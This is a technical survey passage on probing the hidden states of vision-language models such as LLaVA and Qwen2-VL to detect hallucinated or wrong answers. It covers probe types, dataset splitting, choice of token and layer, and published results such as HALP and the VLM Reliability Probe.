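POPE has six questions about each image. If the questions are split at random, with 60% used for training, about 99% of the test questions share an image with at least one training question. A probe could then score well by memorising which images the model often gets wrong. Keeping all the questions about an image in the same set prevents this. With 300 images for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing, the three sets contain 1,800, 600 and 600 questions. The same split must apply to all three versions of POPE, because they use the same images.

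Rescaling replaces each coordinate *h* of a hidden state with (*h* − *m*)/*s*, where *m* and *s* are that coordinate's mean and standard deviation over the training set. Including test examples in either statistic would leak information about the test set into the probe.

Choosing the layer on the test set would inflate the result. If the model gets 90 of the 600 test questions wrong, the AUROC of a useless probe will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.033. The best of 33 independent useless probes would reach about 0.57 by luck. Probes on neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the result is unbiased only if the test set was not used to choose the layer.

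Miyazato and colleagues made more choices than this, so they divided their validation set in two. They trained a separate probe on each layer's hidden states and on each attention head, ranked the probes on one half, and used the other to select a combination of up to ten. They tested on only a tenth of each dataset, or about 173 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions. On these questions, the AUROC of an older probe for Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a standard deviation of 0.076 over five runs, so a difference of a few hundredths between two probes is weak evidence that one is better.

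### Logistic regression

For the linear probe *p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), with *y* = 1 for a right answer and *y* = 0 for a wrong one, logistic regression looks for the **w** and *b* that minimise

−Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + λ|**w**|²

The sum runs over the training examples. For each one, the bracket is the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label, so a confident mistake receives a large penalty. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly it does so.

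The penalty is important because hidden states have so many dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can almost always separate up to 4,097 points perfectly, whatever their labels, so a probe trained on 1,800 questions could fit even random labels. High accuracy on the training set is therefore no evidence that the hidden states contain information about truth.

Miyazato and colleagues used the same penalty strength for all their probes. They also shortened the hidden states with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. This consistently improved their results.

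### Difference of means

A difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation. Let **μ**<sub>T</sub> be the average of the true states and **μ**<sub>F</sub> the average of the false ones. The direction and the score are

**d** = **μ**<sub>T</sub> − **μ**<sub>F</sub>

score(**h**) = **d** · (**h** − **m**), where **m** = (**μ**<sub>T</sub> + **μ**<sub>F</sub>)/2

The probe classifies a state as true if its score is positive. For example, suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers, the true states are (3, 1) and (2, 2), and the false states are (1, 2) and (0, 1).

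- The average true state is (2.5, 1.5), and the average false state is (0.5, 1.5).
- The direction is (2.5, 1.5) − (0.5, 1.5) = (2, 0).
- The midpoint is (1.5, 1.5).
- A new state, (1.8, 0.4), differs from the midpoint by (0.3, −1.1).
- Its score is 2 × 0.3 + 0 × (−1.1) = 0.6, so the probe classes it as true.

The second coordinate has no effect on the score because its average is the same in both groups.

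Marks and Tegmark explain why the difference of means can be closer to the model's truth direction than the direction from logistic regression. Suppose hidden states also vary along another direction, for instance with the topic, that isn't at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression then tilts **w** away from the truth direction to cancel the interference from the topic, which helps it classify. The difference of means has no such tilt if the topic is equally common among true and false examples, because the topic then averages out.

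If another feature, such as the answer word, isn't balanced between true and false answers, it becomes part of the direction. Suppose 70% of the true answers in a training set are "No", but only 30% of the false ones are. The difference of means then includes 0.4 times the difference between a typical "No" state and a typical "Yes" state, so a probe built from it will partly detect the answer word.

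When the test data resemble the training data, Marks and Tegmark get better classification by replacing **d** with **Σ**⁻¹**d**, where **Σ** describes how the coordinates vary together within the true and false groups. In the example above, the two coordinates vary equally and independently, so the correction only rescales the score. But suppose both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 within each group. A state of (1.8, 2.1) differs from the midpoint by (0.3, 0.6). Its uncorrected score is 0.6 (true), and its corrected score is −1.0 (false). The high second coordinate raises the expected first coordinate by 0.48 in both groups, so the dividing line between them also moves up by 0.48. The state's first coordinate is only 0.3 above the midpoint, which puts it on the false side.

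### A small neural network

A network with one hidden layer computes

*p* = σ(**w**<sub>2</sub> · ReLU(*W*<sub>1</sub>**h** + **b**<sub>1</sub>) + *b*<sub>2</sub>)

where *W*<sub>1</sub> is a matrix of weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With 256 hidden units and a LLaVA-1.5 hidden state as input, it has about a million weights, compared with 4,097 for the linear probe, so it can overfit more easily.

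It can also compute things that the linear probe can't. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers: *a*, which is +1 if the model answers "yes" and −1 if it answers "no", and *o*, which is +1 if the object is present and −1 if it is absent. The answer is right when the two are equal. A linear probe's score is *w*<sub>1</sub>*a* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*o* + *b*. Its scores for the two right combinations add up to 2*b*, as do its scores for the two wrong ones, so it can't rank both right combinations above both wrong ones. A network with two hidden units can, because ReLU(*a* + *o*) + ReLU(−*a* − *o*) is 2 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

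A neural network probe's success is harder to interpret than a linear probe's. A linear probe that detects errors shows that correctness itself corresponds to a direction in the hidden states, but a network may only have extracted the answer word and the object separately and then compared them itself.

Several published detectors use such networks anyway. Miyazato and colleagues describe two that followed Azaria and Mitchell's, MIND and MHAD. MIND joins the average of the final layer's states to the state at the last token and passes both through a four-layer network. MHAD first trains a two-layer network to select informative layers and coordinates, then classifies with a four-layer network. Miyazato and colleagues' combination of linear probes on hidden states had a higher AUROC than Azaria and Mitchell's network for all three VLMs on both datasets. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect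 of probe type, because the combination used hidden states from several layers and the network used hidden states from only one.

### Contrast-consistent search

All the probes described so far need labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which doesn't need them. It uses only the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be the right answer to the same question. They developed it for text, but adapting it to images takes only a small change.

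For each image *v* and question *q*, run the model twice, once with "Yes" as the supplied answer and once with "No". Save the answer state each time. The two states differ in the answer word and in whether the answer is true, and the probe should use only the second difference. To remove the first, subtract the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and the average of all the "No" states from each "No" state. A linear probe then turns each centred state into a probability that the answer is true, *p*(*v*, *q*, Yes) or *p*(*v*, *q*, No). Training minimises the average over all image-question pairs of two terms:

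consistency = [*p*(*v*, *q*, Yes) − (1 − *p*(*v*, *q*, No))]²

confidence = [min(*p*(*v*, *q*, Yes), *p*(*v*, *q*, No))]²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term is small when at least one of them is close to zero. Neither is enough alone, as four possible outputs show:

| *p* for "Yes" | *p* for "No" | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
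| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Using consistency alone, a probe could output 0.5 every time, and using confidence alone, it could reject every answer. Together, the terms favour a probe that accepts one answer and rejects the other. To answer a new question, the probe averages its two estimates that "Yes" is right:

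½ [*p*(*v*, *q*, Yes) + 1 − *p*(*v*, *q*, No)]

The first two rows of the table have the same total, so training can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways on the test set and kept the higher accuracy. With 400 test questions, a probe that only guesses would average about 52% under this rule, rather than 50%. Using a few labelled examples from outside the test set to choose the "true" end would avoid this inflation.

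The centring step works best when "Yes" and "No" are right equally often, as in POPE. Suppose instead that "Yes" is right for 90% of the questions, and that truth and falsehood shift a state by the same distance in opposite directions. The average "Yes" state is then close to a true one. After centring, the true "Yes" states are nine times closer to zero than the false ones, so the most common case, a correct "Yes", is the hardest to classify with confidence.

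Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in their ten text datasets and trained each probe from ten random starting points, keeping the version with the lowest loss. This method, contrast-consistent search, had an average accuracy of 71.2% over five models, leaving out a sixth that had trained on most of the datasets. Asking the models directly, with the cut-off adjusted so that both answers were equally common, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. The GPT-J results are the most relevant to LLaVA and Qwen2-VL because it was the only model tested with the same left-to-right design. Its accuracy was 61.7% with contrast-consistent search, 56.0% when asked directly and 78.1% with logistic regression.

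Burns and colleagues made the prompt misleading by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of answers from another model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A VLM version could similarly help when a photograph has a misleading caption, but these text results don't show that it would work.

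A simpler variant skips the training. It subtracts each centred "No" state from the matching "Yes" state and takes the direction along which these differences vary most. Both methods can find the wrong feature if something other than truth dominates the differences. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* by adding random words to prompts.

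Every variant outputs an answer to the question about the image, so researchers can detect the VLM's errors only by comparing that output with the VLM's own answer. The same is true of a probe for object presence.

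## Which tokens should be read: the image, the question or the answer?

In the usual LLaVA-1.5 or Qwen2-VL prompt, the image tokens don't depend on the question, so a probe on them gives the same score to all six POPE questions about a photograph, even if the model gets five right and one wrong. Its AUROC among questions about the same image is therefore exactly 0.5.

It can still beat chance across different images. Suppose half of 3,000 questions concern cluttered images, where the model gets 20% wrong, and half concern simple ones, where it gets 5% wrong. That makes 300 + 75 = 375 errors. A probe that does nothing but separate cluttered images from simple ones has an AUROC of

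½ × (1 + 300/375 − 1,200/2,625) ≈ 0.67

This could help flag difficult images, but it couldn't identify which answers about them are wrong. A probe can only do that if it reads a hidden state that combines the image with the question.

### Putting the question first

Putting the question before the image lets the image tokens depend on the question. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Qwen3-VL-8B by comparing the image tokens' hidden states in a full prompt with their states when the model received only the image. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. When the question came after the image, the similarity averaged 0.91, and it was below 1 because of the system message at the start of the prompt. When the question came first, the similarity averaged 0.86 and fell to 0.62 at the most affected patches.

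The answers got worse, though, when the question came first. NaturalBench, one of the benchmarks in the study, groups related questions and counts a group as correct only if every answer in it is right. Qwen3-VL-8B got 35.1% of the groups right with the question last and 27.0% with it first. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" to every POPE question when the question came first, so its accuracy fell from 87.1% to 50%. As with the original LLaVA, a probe trained on these errors would only have to detect whether the object is present.

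Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, also found image-first prompts more accurate, across three models and three benchmarks. They traced the difference to a narrow band of middle layers, where the hidden states for the two orders diverge sharply. A probe trained on one order may therefore fail on the other. *Seeing is Understanding* (2025) notes that putting the question first doesn't remove the underlying restriction, because the question tokens then can't access the image.

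Abhinandan and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the question twice, once on each side of the image. The image tokens then had the same states as when the question comes first, but Qwen3-VL-8B got 35.0% of the NaturalBench groups right, about as many as when the question comes last. The method worked less well on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers used it to improve answers, but it would also let a probe read image tokens whose states depend on the question.

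They also tested where the model gets its information when the question comes last. On 250 pairs of yes/no questions, blocking attention from the last prompt position to the image in all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B didn't change accuracy. Blocking attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, from 58.8%, while blocking an equally long random stretch of text lowered it by only 0.8 points. The last position could still get image information indirectly, through the question tokens, and this was apparently enough to maintain accuracy. Image and question information are thus first combined at the question tokens, and the question-end state can get the result from them.

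### Models that combine image and question differently

PaliGemma's language model, by contrast, uses full attention over the image and the prompt, and causal attention only for the answer (*PaliGemma*, 2024). Its image tokens can therefore attend to the question that follows them, so a probe on an image token could give different scores to different questions about the same photograph. Gemma 3 is an intermediate case, because its image tokens can attend to one another in both directions but not to later text.

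Llama-3.2-Vision has no sequence of image tokens in its language model. Its designers added cross-attention layers to an existing language model, and in these layers the text tokens take in information from the vision encoder's output (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). This saves computation because the image does not pass through the whole language model. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds that the visual features come from several layers of the vision encoder and that the cross-attention layers are evenly spaced.

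The configuration file for the 11B version on Hugging Face puts them at positions 3, 8, 13 and so on up to 38, counting from zero. A text token's hidden state therefore contains no information about the image until the fourth layer. Researchers can use the first three layers as a control, because any success of a probe there must come from the text.

### One token, an average or all of them

The simplest input for a probe is the hidden state at one token, such as the last prompt token, but that state may not retain all the detail from earlier tokens.

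Mean pooling averages the states of many tokens instead. For a linear probe and *n* image tokens,

**w** · (**h**<sub>1</sub> + … + **h**<sub>n</sub>)/*n* + *b* = (**w** · **h**<sub>1</sub> + … + **w** · **h**<sub>n</sub>)/*n* + *b*

so the probe in effect scores each token separately and averages the scores. Rearranging the tokens' vectors would change nothing. If one vector represents a dog and another a bench, the average may show that both are present, but not which is on the left, unless the individual vectors also encode position.

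Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, point out that the choice of pooling limits what a failed probe can show. They trained probes on simulated traffic scenes to detect, for example, whether a pedestrian was walking left or right. If a probe on the average of all image patches fails, the direction isn't linearly encoded in the individual patches, but it may still be present in their arrangement. They therefore also averaged the left and right parts of the image separately and joined the two averages into one longer vector. A failure on this vector is stronger evidence that the information is missing.

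For the language model's layers, they joined the average image token to the last token of the prompt. The joined vector includes information that has moved from the image into the text, but a successful probe on it doesn't show which half the probe used. Training a separate probe on each half as well would show this.

Concatenating all the tokens preserves their arrangement. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks* concatenated 1,601 patch vectors of 1,280 numbers each, or about two million numbers per image. The same approach would give 2.4 million for LLaVA-1.5's image tokens. A probe with that many weights is even more likely to overfit than one that reads a single hidden state. Concatenation also requires the same number of tokens in every example, so researchers using Qwen2-VL have to fix the image size.

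Averaging hidden states over different kinds of token can dilute the signal from the relevant ones. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would give much the same answer without the image. They tried averaging over the answer's ordinary tokens, over the image tokens plus the final special token, and over the image and answer tokens together. Averaging over the answer alone generally worked best, and they found no signal in the vision encoder. With LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens and a 20-token answer, the answer would contribute only 3% of the combined average.

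Max pooling reduces this dilution by keeping each feature's largest value across all tokens. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared the two methods on text-only models, using features that a small network had learned from the hidden states. Max pooling had a higher AUROC in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, but the average gains were only 0.015 to 0.021. Its advantage might be larger for long image descriptions with a single wrong word, which these experiments didn't cover.

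### HALP: three reading points in eight models

Kogilathota and colleagues compared image and question states directly. For their detector, HALP, they collected 10,000 questions from six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Focus | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| AMBER | objects, attributes and relations | 3,926 |
| HaloQuest | adversarial questions | 2,784 |
| POPE | object presence | 1,230 |
| MME | multimodal reasoning | 885 |
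| HallusionBench | visual illusions | 617 |
| MathVista | mathematical reasoning | 558 |

About two thirds of the questions are yes/no. Eight models answered the questions, and GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference. Its lenient instructions were to flag an answer only if it invented objects, contradicted the reference or was completely wrong. By this standard, about 10% of the answers were hallucinated.

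Three annotators checked 200 cases, and GPT-4 agreed with their consensus on 97%. But if the sample had the usual share of hallucinations, a judge that never flagged anything would agree on about 90%. If the six disagreements were all on hallucinated answers, GPT-4 would have missed a large fraction of the 20 or so in such a sample.

The researchers trained a network with three hidden layers on each of the following:

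- the average of the vision encoder's output, before it reaches the language model
- the hidden state at the last image token
- the question-end state

They took the two kinds of hidden state from five depths of the language model. The table gives the AUROC on the 2,000 questions held back from training. The results for the last image token are from the final layer.

| Model | Encoder average | Last image token | Question end: shallowest | ¼ depth | ½ depth | ¾ depth | Final layer |
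|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
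| Phi-4 5.6B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The paper's text gives slightly higher averages than the table for the three reading points (0.70, 0.71 and 0.89), but the individual final-layer results average to the table's figures. The paper also calls its LLaVA model LLaVA-1.5-8B, LLaVA-Next-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B in different places, and its download link leads to LLaVA-1.5-7B.

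The question-end state gave the best result in every model except FastVLM. In Gemma-3, its AUROC rose from 0.72 near the input to 0.93 at the final layer, while the AUROC for the last image token fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In most of the other models, the question-end score peaked halfway or three quarters of the way through the layers. Scores differ little between the later layers, and since the researchers had no separate test set, picking the best layer for each model would slightly inflate its score.

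Kogilathota and colleagues suggest that FastVLM combines image and text differently, but they didn't test this explanation. A hidden state saved from the wrong position could produce a similar pattern.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probe on the encoder scored 0.79 and the probe on the last image token scored 0.67. The first used an average over the whole image and the second used a single vector from the end of the image sequence, so the gap could come from the pooling rather than from information lost in the language model. For Llama-3.2-Vision, it's also unclear which position the researchers used as the last image token, because the language model has no image sequence.

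### How much of the score comes from the question?

The results at the shallowest depth suggest that much of the signal comes from the question. In Llama-3.2-Vision, the probe on the question-end state already had an AUROC of 0.86, several layers before any information from the image arrives, so it must have relied on the text alone. Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4 had almost the same score at that depth, where their question-end states could have drawn on the image through at most one attention step.

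LLaVA and SmolVLM2 scored 0.50 at the same depth. A probe would get this score from the embedding output if every prompt ended in the same token. The paper's appendix does label this depth "Layer 0", although the main text calls it layer 1. If this depth is the embedding output for all eight models, the 0.86 for Llama-3.2-Vision would come only from the last token of the prompt, which would then have to vary with the type of question.

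Mixing benchmarks makes this kind of shortcut possible because some types of question are much harder than others. On average, the models hallucinated on 47% of the questions about time and video, 21% of those about knowledge and identity, and 7% of those about attributes. The rates for all eight of the paper's subject areas imply that a detector given only the area of each question would have an AUROC of about 0.64. The image-only probes reached 0.69, so the subject area alone would give most of their improvement over chance (0.5). These probes could recognise a chart or an optical illusion without any information about the question. A probe on the question-end state can also detect the wording and format typical of each benchmark.

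The researchers split the questions at random into training and evaluation sets, with the same proportions of hallucination types in each. Both sets therefore included questions from every benchmark. They don't mention keeping questions about the same image in the same set.

If knowing the type of question helps a probe, its score should fall when all the questions are of one type. It mostly did. Averaged over the models, the question-end AUROC was 0.88 for hallucinations about objects, 0.80 for attributes, 0.71 for relations and 0.83 for the rest. (The paper swaps the counts of object and attribute questions between two of its tables, so those two scores may be swapped too.) The unweighted average of the four is 0.80, compared with 0.87 for all questions together.

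By subject area, the score was 0.69 for knowledge and identity and 0.46 for time and video. But it remained at 0.86 for both attribute recognition and general visual understanding, which together make up 60% of the questions. Subject area alone therefore can't explain the whole result, but these areas mix several benchmarks and answer formats, so the probe may have used finer differences between questions.

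The lowest scores are based on few examples. The benchmark has 170 questions about time and video, and about 34 of those would be held out for testing. With 16 wrong answers and 18 right ones, a probe that guesses at random would have an AUROC with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so 0.46 is indistinguishable from guessing. For relations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B hallucinated on 0.87% of the questions, which leaves about three wrong answers to detect.

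Text-only research has found the same problem. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers repeatedly. On questions designed to test the effect of difficulty, a baseline that used only features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did. The hidden states still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty is constant.

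HALP would need a similar comparison to show that its probes detect errors and not just hard questions. Researchers could train the probes on five benchmarks and test them on the sixth. Or they could ask the same question about many images and calculate the AUROC within each question, so that the question's wording alone can't predict which answers are wrong.

### What a score before the answer can mean

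A probe on the question-end state can't be checking a finished answer. Its score is a forecast of how likely the model is to be wrong, given this image and this question. Several things could support such a forecast:

- The question belongs to a type that the model often gets wrong.
- The model is about to answer "Yes", and its "Yes" answers are wrong more often than its "No" answers.
- "Yes" and "No" have nearly equal scores, which suggests that the model is uncertain.
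- The state contains image information that conflicts with the answer the model is about to give.

Only the last comes close to detecting a falsehood. The others can be useful in practice, but a high AUROC doesn't distinguish between them.

"Before the answer" is also slightly misleading for one-word answers. If the model always picks the most probable word, the final layer's hidden state at the end of the question already determines the answer, even though no text has appeared. Two thirds of the HALP questions have one-word answers.

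With longer answers, or when the model picks words at random according to their probabilities, the same question-end state can lead to both right and wrong answers. The probe has to give them all the same score, which limits its AUROC. Suppose a model gives wrong answers 10% of the time to half of its questions and 50% of the time to the other half. Even a probe that knows these rates exactly has an AUROC of only

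½ × (1 + 25/30 − 25/70) ≈ 0.74

where the fractions are the shares of wrong and right answers that come from the harder half, per 100 answers. A single forecast also can't locate an error. If a model is about to describe the park in five sentences, a high score doesn't indicate which sentence will contain the non-existent dog.

A forecast is still enough to decide whether the model should answer. Kogilathota and colleagues propose refusing risky questions or passing them to a stronger model. For Gemma-3, a cut-off of 0.2 on the final-layer probe would have stopped 71% of the hallucinations, and 57% of the refused questions would have produced hallucinations. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 57% and 49%. The researchers chose each cut-off on the same questions they used to evaluate it, so performance on new questions would probably be somewhat lower. About half of the refusals would block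 an acceptable answer, which may be tolerable in medicine but not in a general assistant.

### Reading the answer itself

To find which part of a long answer is wrong, researchers need to read the hidden states of the answer tokens. In a caption, they can read the state at the object's name or at the token just before it, which is the one the detector TruthPrInt uses.

These states also contain clues unrelated to the image. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier to label each token of a caption as hallucinated or not. The researchers ran the same caption through the model with and without the image and saved the final layer's state both times. The states from the run without the image were enough to beat the baseline. The researchers suggest that the classifier had learned where in a caption hallucinations tend to occur.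 Comparing the states from the two runs gave a stronger signal, because the difference between them reflects what the image contributed.

Adding the state of a neighbouring token seems to help little. Schwartz (2026), in *Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions*, used a small version of Qwen3.5-VL to find hallucinated passages in text that other VLMs had written. For each token, the classifier received that token's state joined to the previous token's state. Schwartz evaluated the classifier by the character-level rank correlation between its scores and the annotators' markings.

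Replacing the previous token's state with a second copy of the current one lowered the correlation on English texts by at most 0.008. This loss could be chance, since Schwartz trained each version only once and other changes moved the results for individual languages by up to 0.023. The loss is probably small because causal attention means the current token's state can already contain information from the previous token. Shuffling the previous-token states lowered the correlation by 0.049. Schwartz takes this as evidence that the previous token's state helps, but shuffling also gives the classifier irrelevant vectors, which could lower the correlation even if the correct ones didn't help.

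Whether hidden states from the answer improve on the state at the end of the question depends on how much the answer adds. If the model was already certain to say "Yes", they provide little new information. The text-only study of looped models offers some evidence that they help with longer answers. Its baseline, which combined surface features with the state at the end of the prompt, had an AUROC of 0.71. Adding hidden states from the written response raised this to 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.09 for the gain.

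## Which layers carry the signal?

The signal is usually strongest between the middle and last layers of the language model, but the exact depth depends on the model, the token and what the probe predicts. Models have different numbers of layers, so researchers often compare them by relative depth, the layer number divided by the total. For example, half depth is layer 16 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-7B.

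### Why early, middle and late layers differ

A probe on the question-end state can only detect a conflict between image and answer after the relevant information has reached that token. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, traced its route in LLaVA models. They blocked attention between groups of tokens, nine layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Their 5,525 questions were ones that most of the models answered correctly. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, three connections mattered:

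- Cutting the question tokens off from the image in the first few layers lowered the probability by about 60%.
- Doing the same around layer 10 lowered it by about 21% in four of the six question types. Here the important patches were those showing the objects in the question.
- Cutting the last prompt token off from the question lowered it by up to 30%, mostly in the middle layers.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the question-end state. About halfway through the model, the probability of the right answer in lower case rose from near zero to between 20% and 70%. In later layers it fell, and the capitalised form became more probable. The model thus determines the content of the answer around the middle layers and its capitalisation later.

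Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, studied the same token with probes. They asked the model whether a photograph showed an animal, and trained a linear probe on each layer to identify the breed of the dog in it. Then they changed the question and checked whether the probes still worked. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacing "show" with "feature" cost the probe at layer 13 about 40% of its accuracy, but had little effect in the first four layers or near the end. When they asked for "1" or "0" instead of "yes" or "no", accuracy rose between layers 12 and 15 and then fell. They inferred four stages:

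| Stage | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in the image | layers 1–4 | layer 1 |
| Combining it with the wording of the question | 5–11 | 2–10 |
| Working out the answer | 12–15 | 10–20 |
| Putting the answer into the required format | 16–32 | 21–28 |

The stages are an interpretation, because the probes identified breeds, not correct answers. A drop in a probe's accuracy shows only that the new wording changed the hidden states it relies on. Accuracy in the first layers may also have little room to fall, because the breed is still hard to identify there.

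### Hidden states, attention heads and feed-forward outputs

Some probes take the full hidden state as input, and others take only what one component adds to it. For a given token, the hidden state after layer *l* is

**h**<sub>l</sub> = **h**<sub>l−1</sub> + **a**<sub>l</sub> + **f**<sub>l</sub>

where **a**<sub>l</sub> is the output of the attention step and **f**<sub>l</sub> is the output of the small neural network that follows it, called the feed-forward network. A probe on **h**<sub>20</sub> can use anything that the first 20 layers have written and not overwritten, while a probe on **a**<sub>20</sub> or **f**<sub>20</sub> can use only what layer 20 adds. A peak at layer 20 in the full hidden state therefore doesn't show that layer 20 computed the information.

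The attention output can be divided further into heads. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, 1,024 in total, and each produces 128 numbers per token. A single head can be as informative as a whole layer. *Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations* (2025) ranked probes on one VLM by F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The probe on the best layer, layer 17, scored 0.533, and the probe on the best head, which is in the same layer, scored 0.537. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026), the heads most closely linked to hallucination were also densest in the middle layers.

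*VIB-Probe* (2026) feeds the outputs of all attention heads in all layers into one neural network. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a linear probe on a single hidden state. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the linear probe did slightly better on POPE, with an AUROC of 0.952 against 0.949. On captions with expert labels, VIB-Probe did better, with 0.826 against 0.763. Its advantage on captions could come from using head outputs, using all the layers, or using a more powerful classifier.

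Wang, Jin and colleagues' own detector doesn't use the heads' outputs at all. It measures how each head divides its attention between the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own words, and feeds the differences from that head's normal pattern into a linear probe. They trained versions on different parts of the network. The table gives the AUROC averaged over six VLMs:

| Layers used | POPE | AMBER | Captions, expert labels | Captions, CHAIR-style labels |
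|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.791 | 0.855 | 0.798 | 0.919 |
| First half | 0.956 | 0.963 | 0.833 | 0.939 |
| Middle half | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.836 | 0.935 |
| Last quarter | 0.955 | 0.957 | 0.807 | 0.902 |
| All | 0.965 | 0.974 | 0.844 | 0.946 |

A probe using only the first half or only the middle half of the layers scores nearly as well as one using all of them, so the signal isn't confined to one depth. A probe on the first quarter does much worse than one on the last quarter on yes/no questions, but slightly better on captions with CHAIR-style labels. Part of the signal from early layers in captions could come from word position, because the share of attention on the model's own words tends to change as a caption gets longer.

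### The VLM Reliability Probe

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a heat map of a model's attention shows if its answer can be trusted, as people often assume. The paper's VLM Reliability Probe is a set of tests that compares how well attention, hidden states and repeated sampling predict whether the model's answer matches the reference. It was applied to LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. A companion paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), covers largely the same experiments.

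For the attention tests, the researchers used 1,000 adversarial POPE questions, 90 open-ended prompts and 2,000 questions about counting and positions. They averaged attention over all heads in a layer and over the answer tokens to get one map of the image per layer. They then measured how widely attention was spread over the image patches and how many separate clusters the most attended patches formed. Neither measure predicted whether an answer was correct. The correlations were −0.012 for spread and 0.001 for clusters, with 95% confidence intervals within 0.05 of zero.

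The models rely on the image patches they attend to most. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. But a model can attend to the right place and still answer incorrectly. When asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, PaliGemma attended mostly to the dog, which was wearing a red collar, but answered "No".

These results are compatible with Wang, Jin and colleagues' success with attention. Mann and colleagues averaged over heads and measured where in the image attention falls, while Wang, Jin and colleagues measured how much attention each head gives to the image as a whole. When Wang, Jin and colleagues averaged over the heads in each layer, their scores fell too. Mann and colleagues also trained a neural network on the maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA and got an AUROC of 0.725, so the maps contain some information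 that the simple measures don't capture.

For hidden states, the researchers trained a probe on each layer. For repeated sampling, they had the model answer each question ten times with some randomness and used the share of samples that gave the most common answer. This share is called self-consistency. The AUROCs on adversarial POPE questions were:

| Predictor | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
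|---|---|---|---|
| Attention spread and clusters | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the model's answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Probe on the best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
| Probe on the last five layers | 0.957 | 0.752 | 0.970 |
| Self-consistency | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

The probe was far ahead on LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, but self-consistency beat it on PaliGemma. Self-consistency needs no labelled training data, but the model has to generate ten answers instead of one. When all ten agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time. The usefulness of that agreement depends on the model's usual accuracy, and Qwen2-VL got 87.4% of the POPE questions right overall.

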